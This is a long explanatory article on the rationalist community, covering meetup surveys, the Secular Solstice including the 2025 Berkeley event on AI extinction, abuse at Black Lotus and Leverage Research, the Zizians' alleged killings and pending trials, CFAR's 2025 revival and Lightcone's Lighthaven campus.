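| Have attended a LessWrong meetup | 35% |
| Attend meetups regularly | 16% |
| Have organised a meetup | 12% |
| Have attended a Secular Solstice | 22% |
| Have attended a full CFAR-style workshop | 7% |
| Have found a job or an employee through the community | 13% |
| Have dated someone they met through the community | 9% |

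Only 279 people answered the census, compared with 3,083 in 2016, and they were probably more involved than the average reader. More than a quarter said they had written a post that made the site's front page, which the census organiser took as an obvious sign of selection. The census recorded countries but not cities. Its figure for roommates includes people who live with strangers to save money, so the proportion in group houses must be lower.

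A much larger survey of Astral Codex Ten readers, run around the start of 2025, is probably a better guide to casual readers. About 5,500 people answered its question on meetups, and a quarter had been to at least one, up from 21% in 2022. Only 4% went regularly. Another quarter wanted to go but had not got round to it. Of those who had gone, 64% rated the experience four or five out of five.

### The Secular Solstice

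Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had left Catholicism for humanism, wanted a holiday that fitted his new beliefs. One evening in December 2011, he and 19 friends crowded into a New York apartment to try one out by the light of plasma balls, oil lamps and lightsabers. He had once imagined that atheists and sceptics everywhere might adopt it, but he acknowledged to Religion News Service that it has mostly remained a rationalist tradition (*At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*).

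The Bay Area had its own Solstice within about two years. *Meetup Bay Area Solstice* advertised an evening of group singing on Saturday 7 December, probably in 2013, with the first performance by a rationalist choir. In 2016 the organisers expected 300 people in a Berkeley hall. *2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice* (2016) invited them to remember the true reasons for the season, starting with "axial tilt, orbital mechanics". The 2021 event took place at a science centre in Oakland, with dinner and then about two hours of performance. According to *Bay Area Winter Solstice 2021* (2021), guests paid what they wanted and organisers asked them to be vaccinated against Covid.

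During the ceremony, the songs and speeches grow more sombre as the lights go down, until a section called the Moment of Darkness. Organisers often include a reading from Yudkowsky's essay "Beyond the Reach of God". Its message is that humanity has no "plot armor", the protection that keeps a story's hero alive because the author still needs him. Nobody has arranged for things to turn out well, so people have to make sure that they do. The lights then come back up as the songs turn to what people have achieved and what they might still do.

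A Christian who attended one Solstice felt he did not belong. He objected to barbs at religion, such as the part of the song "Brighter than Today" in which religious people try to silence the discoverer of fire. An organiser of the Boston Solstices replied that he was right to feel he did not belong, because Christianity promises that everything will be all right in the end and the Solstice exists partly to deny that. Another member pointed out that the ceremony could reject this promise without making prehistoric believers its villains. Other rationalists complain that the event is already too religious. Organisers once had the chance to use a beautiful church, but many people objected to its large, immovable cross.

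On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled the 490-seat theatre at The Freight, a music venue in Berkeley, for the Secular Solstice. A live band and the 28-member Bayesian Choir performed. *Berkeley Solstice Weekend* (2025) announced a weekend built around the event, with a regional meetup and rooms at the Lighthaven campus. Some guests travelled from Paris and Berlin.

Arnold had left most of the planning to others for years, but AI was advancing so quickly that he felt he had to host this Solstice himself. He thought it might be the last one, and he had warned LessWrong readers that the evening would deal directly with the possibility that humans might soon go extinct. The audience began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", and the chandeliers dimmed a little with each darker piece. At the lowest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and whispered, "I don't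 think we're gonna make it."

After he sang "The Last Lifeboat", the songs became more defiant and the lights gradually rose. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of nuclear war. He urged people to let AI find them working, singing, playing with children or calling their elected representatives. Several members then spoke about living in a world that might be doomed, including Yudkowsky, who said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The evening ended with Arnold's "Five Thousand Years", in which humans travel beyond Earth and say goodbye to the dying sun.

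Religion News Service saw a guest list that included numerous AI researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. This is good evidence that people from both AI companies and safety organisations go to the community's biggest event. The article gives no number, so they may have been a small part of the audience, and attending doesn't mean they shared Arnold's outlook. Arnold expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to be as pessimistic as he was. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and co-directs the choir, told the reporter that she was "not as doomy as Ray", though she found his fears plausible.

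Arnold had tried to make the evening bearable for people like her. He held three rehearsals, invited people he thought the theme would put off, and was still revising a speech with one of them half an hour before the doors opened. But some people left halfway through, before the parts meant to help them. He thought his biggest mistake was not telling the audience, as the darkness began, that it would be intense and that he had worked hard to leave them better off. He offered refunds to anyone who went home feeling worse.

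According to Arnold, a small minority of those who gave feedback felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while plenty of others found the event moving and even "healing". People who walked out may have been less likely to fill in a form, though he had specifically asked them to. Amanda Luce, who attended, had worried beforehand that a Solstice about AI would exclude newcomers. Afterwards she more or less conceded that point, but defended the event, writing that it had been "for the AI Doomers" and that a community sometimes needs rituals for itself.

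One person who stayed away complained more broadly that rationalists are fixated on pessimism and that building their main holiday around it was unhealthy. This person worried that people might gain status by being sad in public and that organisers might compete to make the audience cry. Arnold took this seriously. He thought the community's pessimistic predictions were roughly right, but that its pessimism had done harm during the pandemic, when some groups stayed too cautious for too long. He also regretted that he had found nobody to speak for people who choose not to work on existential risk.

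He didn't want later Solstices to repeat the focus on extinction, because he thought doing so every year would be unhealthy. He believed the community needed to face the question once, since many members had grief they had never dealt with, and the organisers of an event meant to confront hard truths could not keep avoiding this one without admitting it. He preferred each organiser to speak most strongly to a different part of the audience, as Ozy Brennan had done in 2024 with a Solstice about the daily lives of people who do not expect to change the future themselves.

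People can hold a "smolstice", a ceremony at home for their friends, and *Solstice Season 2025* (2025) linked to a printable programme. It also listed larger gatherings elsewhere, including one in Montreal and another at a farm in Maryland. The Bay Area community celebrates the summer solstice too. *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) announced a day-long gathering on 20 June at a shoreline park in Richmond, north of Berkeley. At eight in the evening, people would march to the water, singing and drumming, to watch the sunset.

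## Abuse cases, CFAR's return and the Lighthaven campus, 2018 to 2026

The misconduct case that led CFAR to skip its 2018 fundraiser concerned Brent Dill, who ran a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus. CFAR had mishandled complaints against him and published an account of its errors in 2019. In a 2025 article on the community's most troubled groups, Brennan calls Dill an alleged rapist. The article draws on interviews with ten people who had been associated with such groups, including Black Lotus.

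The camp took some of its ideas from a tabletop roleplaying game, Mage: The Ascension, and members hoped these would help them cut through social norms and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood the ideas best, which gave him a lot of control. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and each other. When a follower objected to something he had done, he consulted several others and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. He also convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. Anyone who believed this could justify spending almost any amount of time and money on curing him.

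One interviewee thought Dill's cynicism had done more harm than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to learn to trust people again. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp, where he worked sixteen-hour days with a team of a dozen and was good at the job.

Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, also went wrong, though it had no one like Dill. Its researchers wanted a complete theory of psychology, which they called Connection Theory. In "charting", they drew diagrams of how a person's mental processes fitted together. In "belief reporting", someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. This caused trouble because people acted on what they reported. Someone briefly annoyed with their partner might report that they didn't love them, and end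 the relationship.

When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers at Leverage tried bodywork and other alternative practices. Some came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons". This was a metaphor at first, but many of them later treated the occult as a real way to influence the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about demons. Leverage finally split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

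Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated each other, and relied on their employer for meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. The research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not act as a check on the rest. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks caused by her own sessions. But some groups stayed more or less normal to the end, especially those with a practical goal, such as the one that developed the cryptocurrency Reserve.

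Accusations extended beyond these two groups. In early 2023, Time and Bloomberg reported on women who said they had experienced sexual harassment or abuse in effective altruism or the rationalist community. Such reports can't show whether misconduct is more common there than in other social circles.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of about ten known members, named after the blogger Ziz LaSota. She came to the Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI, according to Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for 'Zizian cult' murder case* (2025). Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

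Alexander Leatham, a gifted mathematics student, attended a month-long CFAR fellowship in the summer of 2017, and LaSota attended a similar one in 2018. Both later fell out with the community. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) describes how, in November 2019, Leatham, LaSota, Emma Borhanian and Gwen Danielson used an old school bus and a van to block the entrances to Westminster Woods, a retreat centre north of San Francisco. CFAR's alumni reunion was due to start there about an hour later. The four wore black robes and Guy Fawkes masks and had flyers accusing CFAR of straying from its mission.

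Eighteen schoolchildren were already on the site. After a caller said one protester might have a gun, the sheriff's office sent a SWAT team, a bomb squad and a helicopter. The four-page report it later released does not mention finding a gun. Prosecutors charged all four protesters with felony conspiracy and five misdemeanours, including false imprisonment and child cruelty. Leatham said guards had tortured her in jail, which the sheriff's office denied. A judge suspended her case in October 2022 to have a doctor assess whether she was fit to stand trial, and it was still stalled in March 2025.

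By 2022 the four were living in box trucks on land in Vallejo that belonged to Curtis Lind, who was 80. He obtained an eviction order, saying they had stopped paying rent. Prosecutors allege that in November, two days before the eviction, a tenant known as Suri Dao lured him outside by asking for help with a water leak. They allege that Dao, Leatham and Borhanian then attacked him with knives, and that Leatham drove a sword through his chest. Lind stood up and shot them, wounding Leatham and killing Borhanian. Prosecutors charged Leatham and Dao with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian. In California, attackers can sometimes be guilty of murder when their victim kills one of them in self-defence.

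Five more deaths followed. Rita and Richard Zajko, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. On 17 January 2025, a man stabbed Lind to death before Lind could testify about the 2022 attack. Three days later, the border agent David Maland and a member of the group died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont.

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position |
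|---|---|---|
| Alexander Leatham, Suri Dao | Murder of Borhanian, attempted murder of Lind | Trial postponed several times; Dao's case suspended in December 2025 over fitness to stand trial |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Pleaded not guilty in March 2025; awaiting trial that December |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents | Charged in June 2026; denies involvement |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; lawyers still exchanging evidence in September 2026 |
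| Ziz LaSota | Federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive; state trespassing, gun and drug charges | Representing herself in the federal case, November 2026 |

None of these murder cases had reached a verdict as of the latest reports, and the charges listed against LaSota do not include any of the killings. In March 2026 her lawyer told a federal judge that she might be unfit to stand trial, and the judge ordered an assessment (CP24, *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed*, 2026). The newest report on her, Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026), is dated 12 November.

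Snyder and Youngblut could both face the death penalty. Prosecutors say Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying. Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the Vermont shooting, and wrote in a July filing that there were reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of what officers had said (quoted in Keays (2026), *'Substantial concerns'*). The judge complained in September that the exchange of evidence was too slow. She set another hearing for 23 November (Keays (2026), *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

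The Pennsylvania prosecutor is not certain who shot and killed the Zajkos. He believes that at least two people entered the house, and that if Michelle Zajko did not pull the trigger, she was "certainly aligned with those who did". A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a voice shouting "Mom!" Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that Zajko is also charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland.

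### Why these groups formed

Most of the people Brennan interviewed said that group members had done harm mainly because they believed strange things and acted on them, and that isolation had made things worse. Academics who study abusive groups often explain such harm differently, treating the beliefs as an excuse and looking for the real cause in threats, isolation or a manipulative leader.

For the Zizians, the belief was an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which they should always escalate when threatened. A reputation for never giving in to threats can discourage people from making them, but only if those people know about it and can be deterred. A landlord with an eviction order or an officer making a traffic stop probably doesn't know that the other person follows such a rule, so escalating just starts a fight.

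Brennan points out that members had argued for this theory for years before anyone was hurt. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had little chance to control him. If he did what prosecutors allege, this is good evidence against the simple story that a leader commanded her followers. It is weaker evidence that decision theory was his motive, since people also kill witnesses for ordinary reasons. Brennan admits that anything they write about the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

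The belief that AI might soon destroy humanity made other groups riskier too. Many rationalists feel that nothing matters as much as preventing this, but most people lack the skills for AI safety research or policy. Some attach themselves to any project that might help. Others decide that only their depression or procrastination keeps them from preventing extinction, and will try almost anything to cure it. In a group of people who feel this way, even an argument over the dishes can seem to affect whether humanity survives.

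Brennan asked interviewees what daily life in their group was like, and one remembered "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. Residents of Benton House gave much more ordinary answers. Brennan concludes that groups do better when they have to program, publish or build something, because they find out when they are wrong. Groups that spend their time analysing their members' minds don't find out this way, and if the members rarely see anyone else, nobody will tell them how odd their conclusions have become.

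Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher whom CFAR had profiled, knew both Zizians and people at Leverage. She told Brennan that rationalists learn to distrust mainstream experts and try to work things out for themselves. She added that some cannot do this well, and others look for someone who seems to have worked it all out already. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she said, "but not to the typical authorities."

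### Is the whole community a cult?

Members have worried that the community looks like a cult since at least the 2011 minicamp. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought the Sequences could help give rise to one. The Sequences seem to promise that a reader who masters the art of thinking can solve all their problems and join a small elite that shapes the future. Some newcomers arrive hoping for an authority who will remake them and give them a part in saving the world.

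In Brennan's view, most of these newcomers are disappointed. They find ordinary people who support each other, gossip and hold barbecues with vegan food, and whose thinking techniques are no better than those in an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky, the obvious candidate for a cult leader, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages isolation and rarely tells his readers to do anything. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional", with perhaps half a dozen small groups, some of them harmless, that had very strange beliefs.

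Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed exes, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. Because of these ties, people talked who might have refused a reporter, but the ties also gave Brennan reasons to think well of the community. In the article, Brennan still blames features of rationalist culture that members value, such as "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies.

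One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". This could be right about abuse in general, since nobody has counted abusive groups among rationalists and compared the number with a similar community. Six deaths linked to about ten people are harder to reconcile with this view, but they involve a single group that had turned against the community's leaders by 2019, so they are weak evidence of how other members live.

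Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to be suspicious of any long chain of reasoning that ends in hurting someone. Brennan also wants rationalists to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop acting as if life without such a job were pointless.

### CFAR since 2020

After about five years of what it called hibernation, CFAR announced two trial workshops, for 5 to 9 November 2025 in California and 21 to 25 January 2026 near Austin, Texas. More workshops followed in autumn 2026. CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, since it no longer wanted to look like the only official center for the subject. Readers found this awkward, and CFAR soon said that "the" was fine too.

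The format was much the same as before, with about 25 participants and five instructors, who still taught trigger-action plans and goal factoring. New classes covered pride in craftsmanship, sources of energy for difficult work, and "surprise logs", in which participants note when their own reactions surprise them. Fees ran from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and anyone who felt two weeks later that the workshop had not been worth it could ask for a refund. All the staff worked part-time. Salamon now thought teaching for CFAR could be healthy as long as people also did something else, as Yudkowsky had told her years earlier.

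In 2020 she went through what she called "something of an existential crisis". She had come to think that her work at CFAR, and her recruiting for MIRI, relied too much on getting large numbers of people to fall into line with each other's views, and that this was bound to be useless in some ways. Fear and urgency about AI had made this worse. CFAR no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety, and the announcement describes the workshops as a gathering of "rationality hobbyists" from many schools of thought.

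Salamon was also more open about the risks. She advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first, and asked everyone to leave cannabis and other drugs at home. She worried that people who keep adjusting their own minds can lose the ability to notice, and keep noticing, that something is awful. Like Brennan, she thought people experimenting on themselves need contact with practical problems. People who do this at Burning Man, she wrote, also have to repair electronics in the desert, and they find out at once whether they have succeeded. CFAR's workshops had too little of this, and she asked readers for ideas.

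Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He wrote that a retreat where people question their goals and habits leaves them vulnerable, especially when the instructors have higher status. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without telling them. He thought that more than 95% of participants had been unaffected, and that the danger was to the few whom staff thought they could use. In June 2022 he had emailed at least one of the people he was worried about, urging them to stay out of any such project, and had received no answer.

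Sabien gave no examples, because he did not want to damage the community's relationships more than necessary. A commenter replied that details would do more good, because readers could decide for themselves whether the behaviour was serious and CFAR could respond to specific points. Without details, the commenter argued, the accusation would become an "unanswerable miasma" that people could gossip about for years.

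That criticism is fair, but Sabien had worked closely with much of the current staff, and a second commenter partly supported him. The commenter had often found CFAR helpful, but thought its earlier programmes had also quite often damaged people's thinking because newcomers had too little say in the group's story about itself. CFAR's own 2015 follow-up study could easily have missed the kind of harm Sabien described, because it mostly reported averages and five per cent of its survey respondents would be only about seven people.

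Brennan judged CFAR less harshly. In Brennan's view, CFAR had sometimes blurred the line between developing techniques, managing staff and providing therapy, but never to nearly the same degree as Leverage. It mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that did not seem to make people happier or better off. Both accounts could be true, since Brennan was comparing CFAR with much worse places and Sabien was asking whether he would trust it with someone he loved.

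### Lighthaven

In its announcement, CFAR suggested that people who wanted to support a rationality movement could donate to Lightcone Infrastructure instead, and stressed that Lightcone was a different organisation. Lightcone grew out of the LessWrong team, which had operated as part of CFAR, and took its present name in 2021.

In 2022 Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel on Telegraph Avenue in Berkeley, and began turning it into Lighthaven, a campus with lodging, meeting rooms and gardens. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, lent Lightcone about $20 million for the purchase and renovation, with interest of about $1 million a year. Lightcone had also received money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and later had to settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate.

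Lightcone earns money by renting out Lighthaven, so not all the guests there are rationalists. The campus has hosted LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers, and Manifest, a conference on forecasting. Lightcone also works on AI safety. It runs the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish technical work, and it built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast by a mostly rationalist team.

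Some people object to Lightcone hosting leaders of AI companies while it raises money to reduce the risks of AI. Meeting these leaders on the campus might help their critics influence them, but it might also make the companies more respectable among the people most worried about AI.
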